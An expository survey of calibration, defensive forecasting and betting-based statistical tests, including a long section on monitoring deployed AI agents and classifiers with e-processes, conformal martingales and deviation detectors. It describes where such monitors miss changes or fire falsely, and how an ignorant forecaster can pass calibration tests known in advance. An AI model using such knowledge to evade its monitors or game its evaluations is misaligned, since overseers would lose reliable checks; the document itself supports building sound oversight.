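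Vovk and colleagues compared defensive forecasting, using a kernel that gives weight only to very similar forecasts, with Laplace's rule. After k wet days in n, Laplace's rule forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 2), as would a Bayesian with a uniform prior over rain frequencies. On 1,000 random bits the two methods gave almost the same forecasts. The next 1,000 bits were all zeros, and the 1,000 after that were all ones. The defensive forecasts soon fell during the zeros, then rose towards 1 during the ones after staying near 0.5 for a while. Because Laplace's rule averages over the whole past, its forecast was still near 0.25 after the 1,000 zeros.

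### How small the error can be

The usual measure of calibration error takes the absolute difference between the predicted and actual number of events at each forecast value, then adds these differences. If it rains on 50 of the 100 days with a 30% forecast and on 55 of the 100 days with a 60% forecast, the total error is 20 + 5 = 25. Foster and Vohra's work led to a guarantee that a randomising forecaster can keep the expected total below a constant times T^(2/3) over T forecasts.

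*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) describes how Sergiu Hart proves this rate. First suppose that Forecaster knows the chance of rain that Reality has chosen for each day. Forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into N equal intervals and announces the midpoint of the interval containing that chance. Rounding adds at most T/(2N) to the total error. Luck adds at most √(NT)/2 on average, because the expected gap it causes over n days with the same forecast is at most √n/2. For 10,000 forecasts and N = 34, these bounds are 147 and 292, for a total of 439, or 4.4 percentage points per forecast. By the minimax theorem, some randomising forecaster achieves the same bound on expected total error without knowing Reality's plans. The argument doesn't provide an efficient program for this.

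The exponent remained 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. They related calibration to a board game in which one player picks an empty cell and the other puts a plus or a minus there. The second player tries to leave as few signs as possible, and may also erase minuses to the left of the cell and pluses to its right. The fewer signs that player can leave, the smaller the calibration error a forecaster can guarantee. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for the game and obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288.

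This improvement matters for theory but hardly for practice. The constant in the new bound isn't stated, so the bound gives no numerical limit for 10,000 forecasts. If the constants were equal, the new bound would be 3% lower than the old one at 10,000 forecasts, and it would take about 10⁸¹ forecasts for the new bound to be half the old one. Dagan and colleagues proved that no forecaster can do better than a constant times T^0.54389, so the best exponent lies between about 0.544 and 0.663.

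Part of the difficulty comes from how calibration error is measured. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, consider a program that forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, when it rains on half of the days. Its total error is 0. If it adds a tiny, different amount to each forecast, every value occurs only once, and the total error after 10,000 days rises to about 5,000.

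*Smooth calibration error* avoids such jumps. It is the largest total that the forecast errors can reach when each is multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1, where the weight depends on the forecast and never changes by more than the forecast does. Defensive forecasting keeps this total low without randomising. With the constants that Perdomo and Recht give for one suitable kernel, it is at most √(8T/3) after T forecasts, or about 163 after 10,000.

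Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that no forecaster can improve on the √T rate. Their proof uses a harder opponent than a fair coin, because a forecaster facing a fair coin can offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts that add little new error. Their opponent, Reality, makes such corrections add more error. Reality tracks the total by which rain has exceeded the forecasts, and in a game of 10,000 days it raises the chance of rain above 50% by 0.75 percentage points for each unit of that total. When the total is 20, the chance of rain is 65%. To bring the total down, Forecaster has to announce more than 65%, which creates an error among the high forecasts. If Forecaster lets the total reach 33 instead, Reality makes it rain every day from then on, and the total never falls again. When rain falls short of the forecasts, Reality follows the same rule with dry days in place of rain.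 Against this opponent, every forecaster has an expected smooth error of at least 9√T/155, which is 5.8 after 10,000 forecasts.

A third measure, *calibration distance*, is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Ji and Gu report that a fixed rule published in 2025 keeps this distance to at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence of T forecasts. For 10,000 forecasts, that is an average change of at most about two percentage points per forecast.

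| Measure | Best guaranteed rate | Limit for 10,000 forecasts | Unavoidable error for 10,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecast value separately | T^0.663 | 439, by Hart's argument | Constant not stated |
| Smooth calibration error | √T | 163 | 5.8 |
| Calibration distance | √T | 201 | 2.9 |

### What an ignorant forecaster can pass

Since these guarantees hold for any weather, a forecaster can meet them without knowing anything about weather. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, always forecasting 30% is calibrated. Perdomo and Recht warn that forecasts can be "perfectly calibrated and essentially useless" for making decisions. They also describe a more extreme case. Suppose that each evening a program has to announce an upper limit for the next day's temperature, and the limit has to hold on 90% of days. The program can announce an impossibly high limit on nine days in ten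 and an impossibly low one on the tenth. Its limits will hold about 90% of the time, even though it uses no temperature data.

A more sophisticated test doesn't necessarily expose an ignorant expert. Pomatto and colleagues consider an expert who announces a complete set of probabilities for the infinite future, and a tester who has said in advance which finite histories would refute each possible announcement. An honest expert must expect to pass with a probability of at least, say, 95%. If the expert may announce any probabilities that satisfy Savage's axioms, an ignorant expert can choose an announcement at random and pass with a probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever happens. The proof resembles Hart's. An expert who knew the true probabilities could pass by reporting them, and the minimax theorem then implies that a single random strategy can pass whatever the true probabilities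 are.

Pomatto and colleagues also show when an ignorant expert can fail. Suppose the tester admits only opinions that merge with every compatible opinion. The tester can then pick one sequence, such as endless rain, and reject the expert if it rains every day from the start for a period the expert gave less than a 5% chance. An expert who announces a fair coin fails after five wet days, and one who gives rain a 90% chance every day fails after 29. An expert who chooses at random from a finite list of opinions is certain to fail if the rain lasts long enough. But every expert passes if the first day is dry, so the test rarely rejects anyone.

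Kolmogorov and others held that some events have no probabilities. Shafer (2007) argues in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting* that, in a limited sense, there are no such events, because anyone can make successful probability forecasts for any event that belongs to a series. He adds that the idea of a chance mechanism behind the series contributes nothing.

The result also means that passing the tests is no evidence that a forecaster understands the weather if it knew the tests in advance and prepared for them. A Skeptic who chooses his bets after seeing the forecasts, or keeps his strategy secret, can still learn something from failing to get rich.

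### Tests that use context

Testing forecasts separately in different circumstances can reveal the ignorant forecaster's weakness. Suppose the barometer falls on 2,500 of 10,000 days, and it rains on 90% of those days and 10% of the others, which is 30% of days overall. The program that always forecasts 30% is calibrated, but on the days with a falling barometer it underestimates the number of wet days by 1,500. Shafer uses the term *resolution* for the requirement that forecasts stay calibrated among days with similar information.

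Defensive forecasting can also meet this requirement if Skeptic's kernel compares barometer readings as well as forecasts, and counts two days as similar only if their readings agree. By the earlier bound, the total error on the 2,500 days is then at most √(2 × 2,500), or about 71, so the average forecast on those days must be within 3 percentage points of 90%. The program learns to use the barometer without being given a model of rain.

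*Multicalibration* extends the idea to many overlapping contexts. Each test is a function h(x, p) of the available information x and the forecast p. Forecasts are multicalibrated for a class of tests if, for every h in the class, the total of h(x, p)(y − p) grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. The class can be infinite because Forecaster needs only the kernel, not a list of the tests. Perdomo and Recht also show that adding kernels together combines their guarantees, so one forecaster can be smoothly calibrated and have nearly as low a squared error as the best linear rule of bounded size.

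*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) applies this to whole distributions, including those from which a language model draws its next token (a word or word fragment). A test assigns each possible token a score that depends linearly on a fixed numerical representation of the preceding text. If the representation and the test both have size at most 1, the test's average score on the actual tokens differs from its average under the announced distributions by at most 4/√T after T tokens, however large the vocabulary is. After 10,000 tokens, this bound is 0.04. The text could still have faults that no such test measures.

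Another of their examples is a joint forecast of rainfall in all fifty US states. The tests check each state's average and whether pairs of states, such as Massachusetts and Rhode Island, tend to get rain together. With so many quantities, finding a forecast that leaves Skeptic nothing to bet on can be computationally intractable. Farina and Perdomo therefore efficiently compute a distribution over forecasts against which Skeptic has almost no expected gain, and draw the forecast from it.

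*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) provides evidence from real data. *Boosting* combines many weak prediction rules into a strong one. Noarov and Roth's forecaster chooses probabilities so that its errors have little correlation with any weak rule or with the forecasts themselves. The second condition is weaker than calibration, and they chose it because no forecaster can achieve full calibration at the √T rate. They compared the method with four established boosting methods and with a weighted combination of the four. The table gives average squared errors, so lower is better.

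| Data | Defensive method | Best of the four | Combination of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' subscriptions | 0.0800 | 0.0791 | 0.0790 |
| Electricity price movements | 0.0772 | 0.1007 | 0.1006 |
| Flight delays | 0.2094 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 |
| Office occupancy | 0.0071 | 0.0103 | 0.0101 |

The defensive method maintained one learning program, while each of the four older methods maintained a hundred and took 20 to 66 times as long per forecast. The defensive method did clearly better on two data sets, equally well on one and slightly worse on one. On artificial data designed to suit one of the older methods, it did almost as well as that method (0.1965 against 0.1933). So a guarantee against adversaries need not make forecasts worse on ordinary data.

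Context tests still require judgement. Twenty yes-or-no readings define about a million kinds of day, and 10,000 days are too few to provide a useful record for each. The designer has to decide which days count as similar, and this choice partly serves as a prior. If the tests leave out the informative reading, the forecaster may remain as uninformative as the one that always announces 30%.

### What a Bayesian is assured of

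If it rains on 70% of days, a program whose only models give rain a 20% or 40% chance will keep forecasting about 40% as it conditions on the weather. After 10,000 days, its error will be about 3,000 by all three measures of calibration. A defensive forecaster is guaranteed a smooth calibration error of at most 163 over the same days.

If the Bayesian's list of models does contain the true one, and the conditions for merging hold, the Bayesian's forecasts approach the true probabilities in every context that the models describe. This guarantee is stronger than a defensive forecaster's, which is only that its errors will nearly cancel in the tests it was built to pass.

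The Bayesian also has a guarantee on every sequence, since its total log loss exceeds that of the best of N equally weighted models by at most ln N. Perdomo and Recht derive the same bound from defensive forecasting. Let m be the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by how well each model has predicted so far. In their method the function to balance is

S(p) = m/p − (1 − m)/(1 − p),

which is zero at p = m. This is exactly the forecast that conditioning gives. A Bayesian is therefore a defensive forecaster who guards against one particular set of bets, those that favour the models on its list, and leaves itself open to others.

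An engineer can guard against both kinds of bet by adding a defensive layer that treats the Bayesian program's forecast as one more piece of context. Where it rains on 70% of days, the Bayesian program would keep forecasting 40%, and a defensive layer with the simple kernel would turn this into forecasts that average within 1.4 percentage points of 70% over 10,000 days. The layer's forecasts don't follow from conditioning on the original prior. If that prior was right, the layer can't improve the expected log loss and may worsen it.

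Existing experiments don't show how often the layer would be worth having. Noarov and Roth compared their method with boosting methods, and Vovk and colleagues compared theirs with Laplace's rule on a single artificial sequence. A decisive trial would run a Bayesian program, a defensive forecaster and the combination on the same data with the same information. It should include periods when the data change, and someone other than the designers should choose some of the contexts for checking calibration. If the combination were better calibrated in the contexts chosen by outsiders, without a higher log loss, engineers would have good reason to add the layer. If it were better only in the contexts its designers had listed, engineers could do about as well by giving the Bayesian program models for those contexts.

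## Do betting tests work for monitoring AI systems?

Designers can calibrate an agent's forecasts in the contexts they thought of, but somebody still has to watch the running system for other faults. That person will check the results every day and act as soon as they look bad. Repeating an ordinary 5% test this way will eventually produce a false alarm, even if the system works perfectly. Bayesian and betting methods both offer a solution, but with different guarantees.

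### What stopping early does to a Bayesian

*Optional stopping* means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. It doesn't affect a Bayesian's posterior, which depends only on the prior and the data. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the data favour a 60% coin over a fair one by 7.5 to 1, whether the experimenter planned 100 tosses or stopped there because the result looked good.

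Lindley and Savage both made this argument, as de Heide and Grünwald explain in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017). De Heide and Grünwald also repeat a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, with 20,000 data sets whose true average was zero and 20,000 whose true average came from the prior. Among the data sets with posterior odds of about 3.5 to 1 in favour of zero, about 3.5 times as many had a true average of zero as had one drawn from the prior. Rouder found that the odds also matched the actual proportions when he stopped each experiment as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations.

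The posterior therefore keeps its meaning no matter when one stops collecting data, if the data arise as the prior describes. But many priors are conventions that nobody believes. Jeffreys' standard prior for a coin makes a chance of heads within 0.01 of 0 or 1 ten times as probable as a chance between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who believed it would accept a bet that pays 11 cents if the coin is that extreme and costs 100 cents if it is that close to fair. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior, and most said they would not take such a bet. When the two researchers generated data from one plausible parameter value instead of drawing the value from a conventional prior, optional stopping usually made the stated odds misleading.

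A posterior may not limit false alarms, even if its interpretation remains valid. It does limit them when the tested hypothesis is a single distribution, because the Bayes factor is then an e-process and Ville's inequality applies.

For a composite hypothesis, this limit generally fails. The earlier example tested a 60% chance of heads against an equal mixture of 40% and 50%. If the coin is fair, the tosses soon rule out 40%, and the Bayes factor becomes about twice the likelihood ratio of 60% to 50%. It therefore reaches 20 when that ratio reaches about 10, which happens with a probability of about 9%.

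One exception is the Bayesian t-test, which tests whether an average is zero when the spread is unknown. It gives an e-process with Jeffreys' prior for the spread. Special priors can turn other Bayes factors into e-values, but they are less useful for monitoring because, as Chugg and colleagues point out, recalculating such an e-value after every observation generally doesn't give an e-process.

A Bayesian can reply that operators need more than a limit on false alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sound agents and 10 faulty ones, each with a monitor that raises an alarm when its capital reaches 20. The sound agents may cause up to 50 false alarms on average, so even if the monitors catch all 10 faulty agents, five in six alarms may be false. A prior accounts for how rare faults are. If the capital is a likelihood ratio, prior odds of 1 to 100 for a fault and a capital of 20 give odds of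 5 to 1 against a fault. The operator can combine the two approaches by raising the threshold to 2,000. This limits the expected number of false alarms to 0.5, but detection takes about 2.5 times as long.

### How to build a monitor

A betting monitor has four steps:

1. State the normal condition, which holds as long as nothing is wrong.
2. Choose a bet that has no expected gain under this condition, whatever has happened so far.
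3. After each observation, multiply the capital by the factor the bet returned.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Suppose an agent is working normally if its chance of failing its next task never exceeds 5%. The monitor can bet as if the chance were 10%. A failure then multiplies the monitor's capital by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a success multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. The expected factor is 1 if the chance of failure is 5%, and less if the chance is lower. The capital grows 20-fold after about 31 tasks if the failure rate is 20% from the start, and after about 145 tasks if the rate is 10%.

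A long record of normal performance makes this monitor slower to detect a change. After 10,000 tasks with 5% failures, the capital has fallen to about 10⁻⁷³, and the monitor needs nearly 1,800 more tasks to detect a rise in the failure rate to 20%. A common remedy is to divide the starting capital of 1 among bettors who begin at different times. If the bettor who begins at task n receives 1/(n(n + 1)), the shares add to 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. The detection delay falls to about 225 tasks.

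*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same method in the opposite direction, to certify that an agent is reliable. It tests the hypothesis that the agent's chance of success never exceeds some value, using bets that make money when the agent succeeds. A team may check the capital after every mission and release the agent as soon as the capital reaches 1/α, and the chance of a false certificate is still at most α. The missions may depend on one another in any way that doesn't raise the chance of success above the stated value. The certificate stays in force even if the agent later fails often, so detecting a decline requires a separate monitor.

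### Betting on ranks

Often nobody knows the normal failure rate or distribution. A *conformal test martingale* instead tests whether the data are exchangeable. It scores how unusual each observation is, for example by the size of a forecast error, and ranks the newest score among all the scores so far. If the data are exchangeable, the newest of 100 scores is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Dividing the rank by 100, with a small random adjustment, gives a p-value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

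The monitor then bets on the p-values. One fair bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, which is 5 when p = 0.01 and 0.5 when p = 1. If the most unusual observations have the lowest p-values, the monitor's capital grows during a series of large errors.

In a betting test of whether data are exchangeable, the bettor must not see the original data. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the game is fair for all exchangeable data and the bettor sees everything, the bettor's capital can never change. A bettor who sees only the p-values can make money when the data are not exchangeable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for such monitors, including a version that spreads its bets over many starting times.

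These monitors can miss real changes. Suppose a program's errors used to be sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and now they are always too high but the same size as before. A score based only on the size of the errors will not reveal the change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that some changes leave the p-values evenly spread even when the score makes the best use of full knowledge of the original distribution.

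Betting tests can also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Temperatures rise from January to July, so a monitor that ranks them will raise an alarm every spring even if the thermometer works. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies such a monitor to programs that screen for harmful content. It calls the limit on false alarms nominal, partly because harmless changes in what users write also break exchangeability.

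### Stopping failed attempts early

An agent may go wrong long before it finishes a task with many steps. Some developers use a second model, a *verifier*, to score each step, but a low score doesn't come with a known chance of error. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns these scores into a betting test of the hypothesis that the attempt will succeed. The capital is the probability of the scores so far among failed attempts, divided by their probability among successful ones.

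Nobody knows these probabilities, so the method estimates their ratio from past attempts. An estimated ratio may not be an e-process, in which case the threshold 1/α no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α. The researchers therefore take a separate set of successful attempts, record the highest ratio each one reached, and set the threshold from these values. With their settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful attempts.

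They tested the method on six question sets with three agents. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when the user lets the method stop up to 40% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

| Method | Failed attempts stopped | Successful attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Same ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 84% | 41% |
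| Verifier's score, stop below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score, threshold set from past attempts | 36% | 12% |

Of the methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator stopped the most failed attempts, but the savings were modest. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent used 84% of its usual tokens, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The other methods that started from the verifier's score needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. The experiments used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. It does require new attempts to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

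### Detecting a loss of calibration

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) presents PITMonitor, a program that monitors whether a model's calibration changes. For each outcome, it calculates the probability the model had given to a result no higher than the one observed. If the model gave an 80% chance that the temperature would be 12 degrees or lower, and it is 12, the figure is 0.8. For a calibrated model, these figures are evenly spread between 0 and 1. PITMonitor ranks each new figure among the earlier ones, keeps a histogram of the ranks, and bets that future ranks will fall where past ones were most common.

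The test only checks for change, so it raises no alarm about a model that has always been badly calibrated but may raise one when a model's calibration improves. The signal also fades, because the comparison starts to include figures from after the change and new figures soon look normal.

Farran ran PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. On average it needed 77 observations to detect a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that spread in stages. ADWIN, a detector from 2007, raised a false alarm in 0.9% of streams and also detected the change in all the others. It needed an average of 27, 27 and 115 observations for the same three kinds of change.

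ADWIN therefore did better on everything the experiment measured. PITMonitor's advantage is that it limits false alarms over an endless stream, whereas ADWIN limits them over one window of data at a time, so ADWIN's false alarms can accumulate. The experiment had only 2,500 normal observations per stream, too few to show how much this matters.

### Detecting agents that deviate

Betting can also test whether several agents behave as intended. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that play the same game repeatedly and should be in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain on average by switching to another action. They assign a bettor to each player and each action. In every round, the bettor's capital is multiplied by

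1 + λ(payoff from that action − payoff received),

where payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and λ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If λ = 0.2 and the player received 0.3 when the other action would have paid 0.8, the capital grows by 10%. Two players with two actions each require four bettors, so the alarm threshold is 4/α instead of 1/α.

Small deviations can take a very long time to detect. With a threshold of 20, the paper's bound on the average detection time is about 260 rounds if switching would gain a player 0.5 per round, and about 90,000 rounds if it would gain 0.033, as in one of the experiments.

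When the situation changes from round to round, checking for an equilibrium takes too much computation, so Gauthier and colleagues instead test whether an agent follows a specified policy. They compare the probability of the agent's actions under that policy with the probability under suspected alternatives. In a simulated soccer game, halving the size of a deviation made detection take about four times as long. The same was true in a simulated hunt in which the monitor didn't know how large the deviation was.

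### Monitoring a model that allows for error

A model of an agent's surroundings learned from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong. A monitor that tests the exact model will therefore eventually raise an alarm, but the engineer will learn nothing new from it. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test a credal set instead. The model gives a range of probabilities at each step, and an alarm is evidence that the true probabilities lie outside that range.

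In their example, an agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells, and the model gives every move a 65% to 85% chance of success. A wind that the model leaves out raises the chance to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. A bettor's capital is multiplied by 1.1 whenever a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 whenever one fails. Under the model, the expected factor is at most 0.995, so the bet is fair. In the wind, the capital reaches 20 times its starting value after about 67 moves to the right.

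Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, every monitor that limits false alarms has a betting counterpart with the same limit that always raises its alarm at least as early. The theorem doesn't identify the right bet, and the choice greatly affects detection time. The table gives average detection times when the agent chooses to go left 90% of the time.

| What the bettor uses | Steps until the alarm |
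|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the wind | 130 |
| The agent's position before and after each move | 350 |
| The predicted probabilities alone | 1,200 |
| Separate estimates for every cell and move | 2,100 |

If the agent goes left and right equally often, the bettor who uses only the predicted probabilities can't detect the wind, because moves to the right fail 5% of the time and moves to the left 45%, which averages to the predicted 25%. In tests on 925 cases from 23 environments, monitors with more informative descriptions of each move missed fewer faults. A designer therefore needs some idea of what kind of fault to expect.

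### Too little data

Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* compares four ways of running the language model Qwen2.5, such as answering once directly or sampling several answers, and counts only correct answers that arrive before a deadline. The best method varied with the task and the deadline, but the largest e-value in any comparison was 3.675, far below the threshold of 20.

The two methods had different results on only three of the 120 prompts behind that e-value. Each such prompt can at most double a bettor's money, so betting everything and winning all three times would have given an e-value of only 8. Reaching 20 takes at least five wins. A conventional test would not have found a significant difference either, because three wins out of three have a p-value of 0.125. With 72 comparisons, a threshold of 72 × 20 = 1,440 limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

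### Alarms that never stop

A monitor's limit on false alarms holds only if the system meets the normal condition when nothing is wrong. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested this on a system that corrects its own forecasts as it runs. They left three general forecasting models unchanged and added a small program that learns from recent errors to adjust the forecasts. A conformal test martingale monitored the program's errors. Whenever the martingale's capital reached 20, the system signaled a change in the data, made the program respond more strongly to new errors for a while, and restarted the capital at 1.

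They ran three versions of this system on five real data streams, including weather, electricity and road traffic. With three forecasting models and three random seeds, this made 135 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, we would expect at most about 7 runs to have an alarm. All 135 did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms each. This is consistent with Ville's inequality, because weather and traffic do change, and some of the alarms may have been correct.

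Han and Qu ran two more experiments to find the cause. In the first, the monitor's own code passed, raising an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on independent random scores. In the second, they gave the complete system artificial data made of a smooth, fixed pattern plus independent noise. These data never drift, so at most 3 of 60 runs should have had an alarm, but all 60 did, with 33 to 42 alarms each.

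| Data | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|
| Independent random scores, fed directly to the monitor | At most 1 of 60 |
| Artificial data without drift, passed through the whole system | 60 of 60 |
| Real data, passed through the whole system | 135 of 135 |

The system was therefore turning drift-free data into non-exchangeable scores. One possible cause is that each forecast covers the next 96 steps, so successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, and one surprising outcome affects many scores in a row. Han and Qu's experiment doesn't isolate the cause. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) attributes the failure to this kind of reuse of outcomes, and finds that the errors of an unchanging model can also set off alarms, so the problem can occur without learning.

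The response to the alarms made the forecasts worse. During a short period of large errors in the weather data, the monitor raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps and kept the program in its more responsive state. With one forecasting model, the squared error at the worst step reached 115,500, compared with 9,800 without the monitor, and the average error over the whole stream rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, the forecasts went out of control in all six runs.

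Han and Qu traced these failures to one part of the response, a partial reset of the program's estimate of its own uncertainty. The reset alone reproduced all six failures, while responding more strongly to new errors without the reset caused none in nine runs. When outcomes arrived 96 steps late, the full system no longer went out of control, but its errors were still larger than without the monitor.

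The monitor didn't help with real changes either. On artificial data with sudden shifts, the system took 128 to 155 steps to adapt with the monitor and 95 to 128 without it. Replacing the conformal test martingale with *e-detectors*, which limit how often false alarms occur, also didn't solve the problem. These detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

The useful part of the system, a limit on how far a single extreme error could move the program, needed no guarantee. On one stream, false readings more than quadrupled the unprotected program's error but raised the protected program's error by only 15%. A fixed cutoff without betting did even better against isolated false readings, but with one forecasting model it made the error on clean weather data more than nine times as large.

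### Which conditions an adaptive agent can meet

An agent that learns from experience changes its behavior over time, so its scores will rarely be exchangeable. Other normal conditions restrict only what may happen next, given the past, and learning doesn't automatically violate them.

| Monitor | Normal condition | Can an adaptive agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on failures | The next task's chance of failure is at most the limit | Yes, if the limit allows for hard tasks |
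| Conformal test martingale or PITMonitor | The order of the scores carries no information | Rarely |
| E-valuator | New attempts come from the same distribution as the recorded ones | Only until the agent, the verifier or the tasks change |
| Equilibrium test | No other action has a higher expected payoff | Yes, once it has learned to play well |
| Policy test | The agent follows the stated policy | Not if it keeps changing its policy |
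| Credal-set monitor | The probabilities stay within the stated ranges | Yes, if the ranges are wide enough |

A monitor that enforces a limit on failures can still raise unwanted alarms. Suppose an agent fails 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and a fifth of its tasks are hard. It fails 4.8% of tasks overall, but about thirty hard tasks in a row will probably set off the monitor from the earlier example. The designer can set a separate limit for each kind of task if the monitor can tell the kinds apart in advance.

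Gauthier and colleagues assume that the players use the same strategies independently in every round. The betting argument requires only the weaker assumption that no other action has a higher expected payoff given the past. The tester must still know what payoffs the other actions would have given, which may require a model of the game. When a policy test raises an alarm about an agent that has learned a new policy, the alarm is correct, but it doesn't show whether the new policy is worse.

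The credal-set monitor suits learning agents particularly well. It tests what follows each move, so the agent can choose its moves in any way, including by learning from earlier ones.

Testers can also create the normal condition by randomising. Michael Scott Lindon of Netflix describes how software companies first send an update to a small random group of devices and compare them with devices that still run the old version. A busy evening or a network fault affects both groups alike, so neither is mistaken for a fault in the update. Such a test may follow hundreds of measurements at once, and e-values can limit the share of findings that are false, regardless of how the measurements depend on one another. Lindon recommends the same methods for AI agents that run their own experiments, because an agent that constantly checks its results and builds on lucky ones will accumulate false conclusions.

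In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) estimate a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions without asking them all. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, then draw questions at random with known probabilities. Because the probabilities are known, the confidence sequence remains valid even if the predictions are wrong, though it narrows more slowly. Drawing all questions with equal probability sometimes worked better than the more elaborate rules.

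In *CELEUS*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues report that a similar method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer questions than existing methods. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* extends the approach to rankings based on which of two answers people prefer. All three methods let the evaluator stop as soon as the result is precise enough, but accuracy on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence about an agent whose tasks keep changing.

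### Checking a monitor on normal data

Engineers can test a monitor by running the complete system many times under conditions they know to be normal. If the chance of a false alarm is limited to 5% per run, an average of at most 3 in 60 independent runs should have an alarm. Eight or more runs with alarms would occur only about 1% of the time if the limit held, so that result would be good evidence that the normal condition fails. Each run should last as long as the monitor will be in use. Han and Qu recommend publishing the number of alarms on clean data, a test of the deployed code on data that meet the condition, and measurements of how strongly successive scores depend on one another.

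A good result from a small number of runs doesn't prove that a very strict limit holds. Even if none of 60 runs has an alarm, the true alarm rate could plausibly be almost 5%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without an alarm. If a monitor fails the check, engineers can raise the threshold until few normal runs reach it, as E-valuator does. But the new limit applies only to runs of similar length under similar conditions.

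None of these studies compares betting monitors with simpler ones on an agent in long-term use. A useful trial would run a failure-limit monitor, a conformal test martingale and ADWIN on the same learning agent for months, while engineers introduced faults at random times. They would record false alarms, detection delays, and whether responding to the alarms reduced the agent's total losses compared with having no monitor. Operators would have good reason to accept slower detection from a betting monitor if it stayed within its limit on false alarms while ADWIN's accumulated, and if responding to its alarms reduced losses. If it exceeded that limit, operators could not rely on its guarantee for that agent and could choose whichever detector led to the smallest losses.

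## Do forecasts that pass betting tests lead to good decisions?

A monitor can show that a forecaster has gone wrong, but the agent still has to act every day. The rain program covers the concrete whenever its forecast is above 20%, because covering then has the lower expected cost. If the forecasts are poor, this rule can waste a lot of money. Vovk proves that the rule can't waste much unless Skeptic can get rich by betting against the forecasts.

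### Vovk's decision theorem

Each day, Forecaster announces probabilities for the next K days. The agent picks the action with the least expected loss under these probabilities. A rival also picks an action, by any method, and may look at the forecast first. Losses lie between 0 and 1 and may depend on all K days. Skeptic sees both actions and then bets at Forecaster's prices. He can bet even on events several days away by reselling his tickets as the forecasts change.

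Vovk's theorem covers N days and any ε below 0.3. Skeptic has a strategy that guarantees one of two results. Either the agent's total loss exceeds the rival's by less than

2√(KN ln(1/ε)),

or Skeptic multiplies his capital by at least 1/ε. For 10,000 days and ε = 0.05, the limit is 346 if forecasts reach one day ahead and 916 if they reach seven, or 0.035 and 0.092 a day. On the building site a loss of 1 stands for damage worth 100, so 0.035 a day is 3.5 in money. Covering the concrete costs 20.

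When K = 1, the proof needs only the inequality behind the law of large numbers. Let xₙ be the agent's loss minus the rival's on day n, and let D be the sum of these differences. The agent chose the action with the least expected loss, so the expected value of xₙ under the forecast is at most 0. Skeptic can therefore buy a bet that pays xₙ at a price of 0 or less. If he buys c such bets per unit of capital, each day multiplies his capital by at least 1 + cxₙ, and after N days

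ln(capital) ≥ cD − c²N.

With c = √(ln(1/ε)/N), which is 0.0173 in the example, his capital reaches 1/ε once D reaches 2√(N ln(1/ε)).

Losses average out more slowly when each forecast covers several days. Suppose the program decides every morning whether to pour concrete that needs seven dry days. One wet day can then spoil seven decisions. Skeptic can divide his money equally among seven accounts and use each for every seventh decision, so that the weeks within an account don't overlap. This raises the limit by a factor of √7, from 346 to 916.

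The rival may know things that Forecaster doesn't. In the place where it rains on 90% of the 2,500 days with a falling barometer and on 10% of the other 7,500, a program that always forecasts 30% is calibrated, and it covers the concrete every day for a total of 200,000. A rival who covers only when the barometer falls pays 50,000 for covering and 75,000 for damage. The rival therefore spends 75,000 less than the program, or 750 units of loss, which is more than twice the limit of 346. Skeptic, who needs only to watch what the rival does, ends with more than 20,000 times his starting capital, so the program fails the betting test even though it is calibrated.

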